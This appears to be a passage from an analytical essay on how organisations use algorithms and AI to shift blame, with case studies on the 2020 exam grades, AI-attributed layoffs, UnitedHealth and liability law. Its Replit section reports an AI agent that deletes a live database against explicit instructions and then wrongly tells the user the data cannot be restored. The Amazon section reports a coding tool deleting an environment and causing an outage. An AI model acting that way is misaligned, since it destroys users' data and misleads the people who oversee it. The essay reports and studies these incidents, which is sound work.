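Some firms pay for human help with unpopular decisions. Bartling and Fischbacher quote an advertisement from the McShane Group, which supplies temporary executives to companies in trouble. The group promises that the next permanent leader will start "untainted by any residual negative feelings" towards the temporary one. It evidently expects clients to value this, though they also want the expertise. An algorithm could serve a similar purpose if a firm used it to choose whom to lay off and then scrapped it.

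Freisinger and Schneider (2024) asked people to imagine making layoff decisions. According to Hüholt and Szech's summary, those deciding on their own behalf were keener to delegate to an AI than those deciding for someone else. In interviews, the main reason people gave for delegating was to ease the burden of responsibility. This fits the self-image route, although an imagined layoff is much less of a burden than a real one.

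Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* that the Boston Consulting Group gave more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals the same document, which contained several errors. It told some that a human employee had written the document, others that an AI tool had, and the rest that a named AI "employee" had. Those who thought the AI employee had written it found fewer errors. They also felt less accountable, blamed the AI more for a mistake, and were more likely to ask a colleague to check the work.

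The result fits Joo's finding that people hold an AI more responsible when it seems to have a mind. It also shows how blame can shift inside a firm without anyone planning it. Nearly a third of the managers BCG surveyed presented AI as a teammate or employee, and more than a fifth listed AI agents on organisation charts. According to Matthew Kropp, who led the research, the managers hoped this would make staff more willing to accept AI. Presenting AI as an employee did not make participants keener to adopt it, and those who read about the AI employee worried more about losing their jobs.

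The employees' excuse does not help the firm. A recruiter who trusts "Tony from screening" and misses a biased rating may feel less guilty, but the firm is more likely to face a scandal. If BCG is right, a sensible firm would want to prevent this blame shifting, because it makes employees careless in ways that harm the firm.

Public officials may have a stronger motive than managers to seek protection from blame, since voters and reporters scrutinise their decisions. But in survey experiments about judges in the United States, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy found that using an algorithm's advice did not protect officials from blame. Officials who expect protection may therefore be mistaken, but they could still act on that expectation, and following an algorithm may reassure them even if it does not reassure the public.

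None of the studies described here examined organisations deciding whether to adopt AI, so they cannot show how often blame avoidance is the reason. Firms also buy AI to save money, work faster or make better decisions. To isolate blame avoidance, a field study would need a change in firms' exposure to blame that did not affect the cost or quality of their tools. For example, a new law might make some employers publish the name of the manager responsible for each round of layoffs. If those employers then began using algorithms to choose whom to lay off, while similar employers outside the law did not, blame avoidance would be a likely explanation. The researchers would still have to check whether the named managers wanted to make fairer decisions instead, perhaps by looking at whether they tested the algorithm for bias before using it.

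## Organisations that blamed the algorithm

An organisation's explanation of harm done by an algorithm is some evidence of which excuses it expects people to accept. This is weaker evidence for the fourth premise than a good field study would provide, because the explanation comes after the harm. A manager who never thought about blame when buying the system may still blame it when reporters ask about the harm.

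The cases below probably also make blaming the algorithm look less successful than it is, because reporters have little to write about when a firm blames its software and everyone accepts the explanation. Air Canada's attempt to disown its chatbot's advice, for example, is famous because a tribunal rejected the argument.

### Two formulas in 2020

The best-known case involved an ordinary statistical formula. When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the British government cancelled exams in England. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep the pattern of grades roughly the same as in earlier years. Teachers proposed a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in every subject. Except in small classes, Ofqual set the proposed grades aside and used only the rankings. It awarded grades in rank order so that each school's results would resemble its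 past results, adjusted for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams.

Almost 40% of A-level grades, which decide university places, were lower than teachers had proposed. A strong pupil could lose a top grade because few earlier pupils at the same school had earned one. After four days of protests, the government let pupils keep the grades their teachers had proposed. Nine days later, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results.

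The formula stopped grades from rising, as ministers had wanted, although "mutant" suggests a change that nobody planned. It was unfair to strong pupils at weak schools because of the method Ofqual had chosen, which people could have examined before any pupil got a grade.

Teaching unions immediately attacked Johnson's explanation. The head of Ofqual, Sally Collier, had resigned the day before the speech, and the government removed the most senior civil servant in the education department on the day of the speech. Williamson, whose instruction these officials had carried out, kept his job for another year, though Johnson's explanation may not have been the reason. When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, Williamson promised to trust teachers rather than algorithms. That was a real change in practice, and it also kept attention on the algorithm.

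In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used a points formula to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Many of its roughly 1,300 residents, who are doctors still in training, treated COVID patients, but only seven residents made the list. The formula gave points for age and for the risk in a person's workplace. Residents are young, and they move between departments, so they had no fixed workplace to earn points for.

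When Stanford's medical residents protested about the vaccination list, an administrator told them that ethicists and infectious-disease experts had spent weeks on a complex algorithm that clearly hadn't worked. The algorithm was actually a short set of rules, and anyone who counted the residents on the list would have seen the problem. The residents rejected the explanation, and Stanford's leaders apologised and promised to vaccinate them soon.

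The pupils and the residents had an advantage over most rejected job applicants, because they all got the news at about the same time and could easily compare results.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes programs from plain-language requests. Although he had told it to change nothing without permission, the agent deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. When he asked what had happened, it produced an apology that described a catastrophic failure and a moment of panic. It also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

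A language model can produce an apology like this whatever caused the error, so the text is poor evidence of what went wrong. It read like an employee's confession and would have made a convenient excuse, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not use it. He wrote that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible, offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones. As with Facebook's promise to fix its advertising categories, the remedy showed that the company could have prevented the problem.

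Replit had little to gain by blaming the agent, because the agent is its product. Blaming Lemkin would also have been hard, because he had posted the whole episode online as it happened.

### Job cuts attributed to AI

Layoffs provide far more cases. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, records the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) puts the total for January to November 2026 at 692,510, down 41% from the same months a year earlier. Between those two periods, the number attributed to AI rose from 54,694 to 142,393, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026). Judging by the firm's *Challenger Report* (2025), employers had cited AI for only about 17,000 cuts in 2023 and 2024 combined.

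The table adds figures for single months. Those for January come from Quartz (2026) and those for May from CME Group (2026).

| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts for which employers cited AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| January 2026 | 108,435 | about 7,600 | 7% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
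| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Cuts for all other reasons fell by about half, from 1.12 million to 550,000. AI may have become a bigger cause of layoffs while other pressures eased, or companies may now attribute to AI some cuts that they would once have called restructuring. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the figures record what employers say, not what drove each cut. They therefore can't show which explanation is right.

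The monthly swings are another reason for caution. The numbers fell 97% between May and October, though AI's ability to replace workers did not fall by that much. They probably depend mostly on when a few large companies announce cuts, some of which are years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

Some companies have openly attributed job cuts to AI. Block, Jack Dorsey's payments company, cut 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce, and credited productivity gains from AI (Fortune, 2026). *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) lists cuts in the first quarter of 2026 of about 30,000 at Oracle, 16,000 at Amazon and 11,000 at Dell, and reports that nearly all the companies it lists gave AI-related restructuring as the main reason. It notes that a firmer conclusion would require data on job postings and on where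 workers go next. In November, makers of consumer products and insurers also cited AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, says in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that they tied it to long-term plans for how work gets done.

Other evidence suggests that AI is replacing fewer workers than these announcements imply. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labour data do not show AI replacing workers in large numbers. The investor Scott Dylan, quoted in Quartz, cites Forrester's finding that many companies announcing AI layoffs have no mature system ready to do the work. On this account, they are cutting jobs because of what they expect AI to do later.

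When a company says it laid off staff "because of AI", it may mean that software already does their work or that managers expect it soon will. The company may also have cut staff to pay for its investment in AI, a possibility that Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University raises in Quartz. In that case AI is a cause of the layoffs even if it never does any of the lost jobs.

### What companies gain by citing AI

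A company that hired too many people during the pandemic can admit the mistake or say that technology has changed the work. Schloetzer thinks the second explanation makes an executive look like a visionary instead of "someone cleaning up their own mess". It is also hard to disprove, because AI's effects on a large company are complicated. Tamas Hevizi of Tungsten Automation adds that investors have rewarded stories about innovation in the past.

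Citing AI to justify layoffs is a different excuse from the one in the hiring experiments, because nobody thinks that an AI decided to cut half of Block's staff. In the path model, the layoffs are intentional, so observers ask for the managers' reasons, and the managers offer AI as a good one. The algorithmic outrage deficit depends largely on the belief that software has no prejudice, which has little to do with whether a company was right to cut jobs. People might still blame a company less for layoffs that seem unavoidable, but they might blame it more if it seems to prefer machines to its staff.

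There is little evidence that the excuse works. Dylan runs an AI investment fund and Hevizi's company sells automation software, so neither is neutral. Employees may well be hard to convince, since they can often see whether the company has any AI that could do their jobs. Dylan cites a Mercer report in which the share of employees worried about losing their jobs to AI rose from 28% in 2024 to 40% in 2026. But those employees may be worried because they believe what companies say about AI.

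Companies can also announce layoffs without mentioning AI. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, cut 1,700 jobs in January 2026 despite strong results, and its finance chief said the aim was to reduce layers and let engineers do their work. Schloetzer suggests that companies state how many jobs were lost to each cause, for instance 150 of 500 to automation and the rest to market conditions. Such a breakdown would be easier to check later.

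### The same question on a state form

Since March 2025, New York State has required employers filing notice of a mass layoff to say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to it and, if so, which technology. These filings are not aimed at investors. By the end of January 2026, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had said that it did, according to WIRED's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) found that still none had done so by May.

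Chance is unlikely to explain why none of the 160 companies ticked the box. If each had even a 3% probability of ticking it, the probability that none would is less than 1%. The companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which have talked about adopting AI, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

National Law Review suggests that either AI isn't contributing to mass layoffs in New York or companies aren't reporting it when it does. It also gives innocent reasons for not reporting it. The state did not amend the underlying law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. They may also be unsure what counts as automation, or whether it has to be the only cause of the layoffs.

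Companies also have less innocent reasons not to tick the box. Ticking it brings them no benefit from the state and may attract legislators' attention. One bill before the New York legislature would require a 90-day transition for workers displaced by automation, with civil penalties of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations. A company that expects such a law has some reason not to record that it replaced workers with automation.

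Amazon gave different accounts of its job cuts in October 2025. An internal memo mentioned the need to adapt to "transformative technology". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors the reason was "culture", because the company had grown too fast and needed to be lean. Amazon did not cite technology on the state's form. All three accounts could be honest if AI was one of several causes, but the variation means that a single announcement does not reliably explain why people lost their jobs.

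Most of the companies that filed in New York had not publicly blamed AI for their layoffs, so the filings don't show widespread hypocrisy. But they suggest that companies are more willing to cite AI when it might help them than when it might hurt them.

### UnitedHealth and its human reviewers

Some organisations instead insist that people, not the AI, made the decisions. In 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the American health insurer, over its refusals to pay for care after hospital stays. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the public insurance system for older Americans. The families said that a program called nH Predict, made by the company's subsidiary naviHealth, had overridden doctors who had approved the care.

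According to Killoran and Park's summary, the lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. The 90% figure is based on denials that patients overturned on appeal. If so few patients appeal, and those with strong cases are the most likely to, the tool's error rate across all patients could be much lower.

UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. It says that nH Predict was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. An insurer hoping to be blamed less because it used AI would probably say that the algorithm made the decisions.

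UnitedHealth takes this position because of what it promised customers. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs point to plan documents stating that clinicians would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth kept that promise if clinicians made the decisions, whatever patients think of the result, but it may have broken its contracts if the tool in effect made them, even where the refusal was medically sound. Pointing to its own reviewers therefore answers the accusation that matters most in this lawsuit, though it does not clear the company of blame.

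Records of how long reviewers spent on each patient and how often they departed from the tool's predictions would help to show whether the clinician or the tool made the decision. A clinician's signature alone does not show this, just as a recruiter's approval of every rating does not.

A judge allowed part of the case to proceed in February 2025, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The plaintiffs have sought internal records, and in March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents. It granted their requests wholly or partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

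Both sides then asked for more time. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for asking to bring the case on behalf of all affected patients (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). By August, the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) says the company blamed the delay on not having understood the plaintiffs' theory of damages.

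That dispute has nothing to do with whether a person or a program refused the care. Almost three years into the case, the court had not ruled on that question, and UnitedHealth had paid no damages in it. Killoran and Park use the case as an example of responsibility spreading across developers, administrators and automated processes until nobody is clearly responsible. But the families could easily find someone to sue, because UnitedHealth owned both the developer and the insurer. They have struggled instead to prove what happened inside the company.

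### Amazon and its coding tool

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers let Kiro make changes to a system in mid-December, and the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour outage of a service that lets customers track their cloud spending, but only in one region in mainland China. A senior employee told the newspaper that this outage and another were "small but entirely foreseeable".

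In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual changes. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon also called the report of a second outage at its cloud business "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

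Amazon's account and the newspaper's are compatible. The engineer's permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Gizmodo concedes that a person could have made the same error, but points out that Kiro made this one. Both explanations leave out the managers. According to Gizmodo, Amazon had pushed its employees to use Kiro instead of rival tools. Somebody also decided how much an agent could change without a second person's approval.

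The pattern recurred in March, when Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in a week. One lasted six hours and stopped customers from checking out, according to a Wharton School article also called *Governing AI Agents*. A briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the note also referred to new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

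Someone deleted the reference to AI from the document before the meeting, according to a CNBC report that Fortune cites. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI, and that the cause was an engineering team's error, which Amazon's systems had allowed to spread too far. Outsiders can't tell whether the deletion was a correction or an attempt to protect the product.

Amazon's next steps are more informative. After the December outage, it required peer review before anyone could get access to live systems, which fits its claim that the problem was access. After the March outages, according to Fortune, the executive in charge told staff that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon would have had little reason to single out those changes if it thought AI was irrelevant. The new rule could just be a sensible precaution, but it suggests that managers took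 the risk from AI more seriously than the company's public statements implied.

Amazon has a clear interest in blaming people, because it sells these tools to its cloud customers. Those customers can guard against a badly configured role by checking their own settings, but they can do much less about a tool that makes dangerous choices, and might not buy it. GeekWire reports that the company planned about $200 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, so doubts about its agents could cost it far more than an engineer's embarrassing mistake.

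Amazon would have gained little anyway from people's tendency to blame AI less than they blame humans. Nobody suspected an engineer of breaking a spending dashboard out of malice, so there was no moral outrage to reduce.

### How the cases compare

| Organisation | What it blamed | Whom it had to convince | Did they accept it? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British government | The algorithm | Pupils and parents | Largely not | Teachers' grades replaced the formula |
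| Stanford | The algorithm | Its own doctors | No | Residents got earlier access to vaccines |
| Replit | Its own safeguards | Customers | No excuse to accept | Separate databases |
| Companies cutting jobs | AI | Investors and staff | Unclear | Varies by company |
| UnitedHealth | Says people decided | A court | Not yet decided | No change known |
| Amazon | Engineers' errors | Cloud customers | Sceptical press, customers unknown | Tighter review of changes |

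Companies that wanted to look modern preferred to blame AI, as did leaders facing people whom a formula had treated unfairly. An insurer that had promised human decisions and a company that sells the machine preferred to blame people, so these organisations did not follow a general rule that blaming a machine is safer. If managers do anticipate how others will judge them, they seem to consider the particular audience and what it can do to them.

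None of the cases shows that an organisation adopted an algorithm to escape blame. The British government needed to award grades without exams, and Stanford had too few doses for everyone. Amazon wanted faster programming and a product to sell. The cases support a weaker version of the fourth premise, in which organisations choose whatever explanation suits them after something goes wrong. That can still reduce the sanctions they face, but it wouldn't make them use more AI unless they expected to be able to use the excuse.

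Even when an excuse was rejected, whoever made the main decision did not always face a heavy sanction. Williamson, for example, kept his post. An organisation could also change its practice without admitting that its AI was at fault. Amazon tightened its rules while denying that AI had caused the outages.

A fairer sample would include incidents that never reached the press. Amazon reviews its failures through an internal process called Correction of Error, whether or not customers noticed them. If researchers could compare many such reviews from several companies with the companies' public explanations, they could count how often those explanations shifted the blame from managers to software, or from software to staff. They could also see whether the companies that shifted the blame went on to fix the problem.

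## What the law does with blame placed on an AI

An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot be sued, bear legal fault or pay damages. Any fault a jury would like to assign to it must go to someone else or to no one. The fifth premise is that the law does not make up the difference when the public blames a firm less for what its AI did. Courts and legislatures have mostly refused to accept AI as an excuse, but a firm may still pay less than it would have for an employee's mistake, because the fault can be assigned to a user or a victim instead.

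### An airline and its chatbot

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling to a relative's funeral. It assured him that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy required passengers to apply before they flew. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

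British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected both arguments in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. The tribunal thought it obvious that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a larger case might have brought out better arguments. But the committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence. Air Canada's other argument, that the customer should have checked, is more dangerous to victims because courts often reduce damages when a victim was careless.

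### How a court can reach the deployer

A victim's most direct route to compensation is a negligence claim against the firm that deployed the AI. The victim has to show that the firm owed a duty of care and that its carelessness caused a foreseeable loss. The court examines the firm's own conduct, such as whether it compared men's and women's star ratings, so it doesn't need to decide whether software can be at fault. If the firm took every reasonable precaution, it owes nothing and the victim bears the loss.

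Vicarious liability could help that victim, because it makes even a careful employer pay for an employee's wrong. Nguyen and colleagues cite the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which the employer takes on the employee's entire share of fault. In a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two to get 64%, above the 60% threshold at which Pennsylvania can make one defendant pay every defendant's share of the damages.

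If courts treated an AI like an employee, a deployer would gain nothing from a jury's tendency to blame the AI and couldn't reduce its liability by replacing staff with software. But this is only an analogy so far. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee did something wrong, and courts have no settled test of whether software was careless. They could ask what a careful person would have done in the same job, though that might be too lenient towards a machine that should perform better than people.

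Under American law, an employer can be liable for discrimination it didn't intend. Title VII, the law behind the lawsuit in Bigman's eighth study, forbids hiring practices that screen out one group disproportionately, unless the employer can justify them as necessary for the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Using an algorithm helped the firm in that study, where the women alleged intentional discrimination, but an algorithm's apparent lack of prejudice is no defence in a disparate-impact case.

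The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this rule. Chang (2026) lists the steps in *Algorithm as Agent*. In January 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. In April, an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money.

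None of this changed Title VII, so rejected applicants can still sue. But they now have less help from federal investigators, and statistical evidence about a hiring tool is expensive to gather. A firm that loses a case will pay as much as before, but it is less likely to face one.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case about hiring software is against the software's developer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening platform. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

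Title VII covers employers and "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was an agent because employers had handed part of their hiring to it. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue on this theory. She found that nothing in the statutes distinguishes delegating a task to software from delegating it to a person.

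An agent normally works under the control of whoever appointed it. Chang argues that the right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it and cannot see how Workday's software reaches its results. An employer can cancel the contract, switch off a feature, audit the results or overrule a rejection. An employer with those powers can hardly blame the software and claim to have had no control over the decision.

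In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join the age-discrimination claim as a group. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, as two federal appeals courts had held. Lin was not persuaded. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing sums up the effect of her 6 March order as "not much, carry on", though some commentators treated it as a landmark.

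In a more important ruling in June, Lin held that California's discrimination law could protect applicants outside the state because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also allowed a claim that the software treats gaps in employment history as a sign of disability. Workday says its tools consider only qualifications and that it tests them rigorously.

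By November, more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings in which Workday asked Lin to break up that group and refuse wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says each customer chooses which features to switch on, and there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000.

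Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The features may have done no harm, or it may just be that most applications end in rejection or silence anyway, in which case applicants' reports can't settle the question. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

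Like UnitedHealth, Workday says that people made the decisions, while an employer might say that the software did. Agency law lets a court hold both Workday and the employer liable, but only if someone sues both, and no employer is a defendant in Mobley's case.

### Why product liability mostly stops at the maker

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. Under its strict form, the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Nguyen and colleagues trace one justification to a California judge, Roger Traynor, who argued in 1944 that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers.

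A firm that deploys an AI system is usually a customer of the firm that developed it. If the brakes of a delivery van fail, an injured pedestrian can bring a product liability claim against the van's maker. To win a claim against the delivery company, the pedestrian has to show that the company drove or maintained the van badly. A firm that licenses a hiring tool is in the delivery company's position. Killoran and Park therefore place developers under product liability and deployers under negligence. No American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability specifically for AI products.

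The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will go further by treating software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. A deployer can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product, but not if it only uses one. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover discrimination alone, so a woman rejected by a biased tool could not claim under the directive on that basis.

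In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a firm's carelessness had caused what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. People harmed by a careless deployer therefore still depend on each country's rules of proof.

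### Laws that rule out the excuse

California has banned Air Canada's argument by statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The ban therefore covers firms that use AI as well as those that develop it.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that judges would exclude any evidence about how an AI had behaved. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316*, the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available. The final text expressly preserves evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The table shows how this text applies to the hiring firm.

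| What the firm argues | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The tool marked women down by itself | No |
| The ratings made no difference to who got an interview | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| We tested the tool, and nobody could have foreseen this failure | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The vendor hid the defect from us | Yes, as evidence of another party's fault |

AB 316 bars a firm from arguing that its AI acted on its own, but the firm may still argue that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do. Both arguments can rest on the same facts, though to make the second, the firm must at least explain what it did to predict the AI's behavior. The law therefore leaves room for the genuine excuses that philosophers discuss as responsibility gaps.

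The statute also does not stop a firm from blaming a user, and when mock jurors could no longer blame the AI, many moved its fault to the user or the victim. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Plaintiffs still have to prove every part of their case.

Connecticut adopted a similar rule for employers in May 2026, as part of a law that Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* describes as narrower than Colorado's. Since 1 October, an employer there cannot defend itself against a discrimination complaint by blaming its automated tool. According to Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*, a court may consider the employer's testing for bias.

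Leniency for firms that test their AI may be a weak incentive. In the earlier invented example, an audit of the AI cost $400,000 and saved the firm $384,000. If the audit also eliminated the $500,000 legal cost of any later scandal, it would save only $5,000 more, because the audited firm would have just a 1% chance of a scandal.

### Colorado's division of fault

In May 2026, Colorado replaced the broad AI law it had passed in 2024. The old law covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, while the new one covers technology that "materially influences" one, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and similar matters.

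Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, using an AI tool is no defence to any legal obligation. In discrimination cases under state law, courts must divide liability between the deployer and the developer according to how much each was at fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer had intended, marketed or agreed to. For example, an employer that uses a scheduling tool to rank job applicants can't expect the tool's developer to share liability.

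Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $50,000 and finds the employer 60% at fault and the vendor 40%. The employer owes $30,000. The new law adds no joint liability, so if the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant loses the other $20,000 unless existing Colorado law lets her collect it from the employer.

So a Colorado employer gains nothing by blaming its AI but may gain a lot by blaming the vendor that built it. Blaming the vendor is often fair, since it may have chosen the data that caused the bias. But it could also give the employer less reason to check the tool, just as splitting the sanction made the $300,000 audit unattractive to both companies in the earlier example.

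Large companies often use contracts to shift such costs, with one promising to pay the other's damages. Colorado voids these promises when they would cover a company's own part in illegal discrimination, though the company can still buy insurance. A powerful vendor therefore can't use a contract to push its share of the damages onto its customers, and a powerful employer can't push its share onto a small vendor.

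The law also requires a deployer to tell people within 30 days what part the technology played in a decision that went against them, and to offer a human review where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and not default to the system's output, so a recruiter who approved every rating would not qualify. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and firms usually get 60 days to correct a violation before facing a lawsuit. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one full-time employee.

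### One $100,000 injury under three rules

Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer how to repair a gas heater. The customer uses the advice on a neighbour's heater, and the neighbour is injured and suffers $100,000 in losses. A jury wants to put 50% of the fault on the shop, 30% on the customer and 20% on the AI, but it has to move the AI's 20% to somebody else. The customer has no money or insurance, so the neighbour gets only what the shop pays.

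Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the neighbour can collect from the shop everything the defendants owe. The columns below for these two rules deduct the neighbour's own share of fault. The last column combines proportionate liability with contributory negligence, under which a neighbour with any fault gets nothing.

| Who takes the AI's 20% | Shop / customer / neighbour | Proportionate | Joint and several | Contributory negligence |
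|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 70 / 30 / 0 | $70,000 | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Customer | 50 / 50 / 0 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Neighbour | 50 / 30 / 20 | $50,000 | $80,000 | $0 |

Under proportionate liability, the shop saves $20,000 if the jury assigns the AI's share of the fault to someone else. Joint and several liability removes that saving when the fault goes to the customer, but not when it goes to the neighbour. Contributory negligence gives the shop far more reason to blame the victim, because it would pay nothing if the jury found the neighbour even 1% at fault. Many American states now use a milder version that bars victims from recovering damages only once their share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%.

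In the first two rows, the neighbour would receive the full $100,000 under every rule if the customer could pay. A shop that had paid the customer's share could normally recover it from the customer. The choice between proportionate and joint liability therefore determines who bears the loss when a defendant cannot pay.

Dividing an insolvent party's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault is a compromise between the two. In 1983, for example, a California court raised shares of 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. In the table's last row, the shop and the neighbour would split the customer's 30% five to two, so the shop would pay about $71,400.

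If courts treated the chatbot as the shop's employee, the AI's 20% would always go to the shop, as in the first row.

### Joint liability for careless deployers

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and unintentionally cause the same indivisible harm. Users usually have less money than deployers, so the rule would protect victims when a jury shifts the AI's fault to the user. In the heater case, the rule would double what the neighbour gets in the second row.

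There are precedents for applying joint liability to particular kinds of harm. Nevada and Oregon generally make each careless defendant pay only its own share, but keep joint liability for certain kinds of pollution, such as toxic spills. The new European directive applies joint liability to defective products, including AI.

One objection is that jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. The experiment gives some reassurance. Before learning the rule, jurors had given the company no fault in 58 records, and they changed only two of these afterwards. One change would have exposed the company to $10,000 in damages, and the other, which the juror did not explain, to $90,000. Both changes came in the kidnapping and diet cases, where the company had no clear part in the harm.

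Two records are too few to measure the risk well. The researchers estimate that the rule raised the company's chance of being assigned any fault by 0.6 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 7.5. Real jurors also deliberate together, which might restrain or spread such changes.

The rule can also be harsh when it works as intended. A company with 1% of the fault could have to pay the share of a bankrupt user with 98%. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the cost might slow small AI companies, but expect the stronger incentive for safety to justify it. Some small companies wouldn't have that incentive, because they couldn't pay even their own share.

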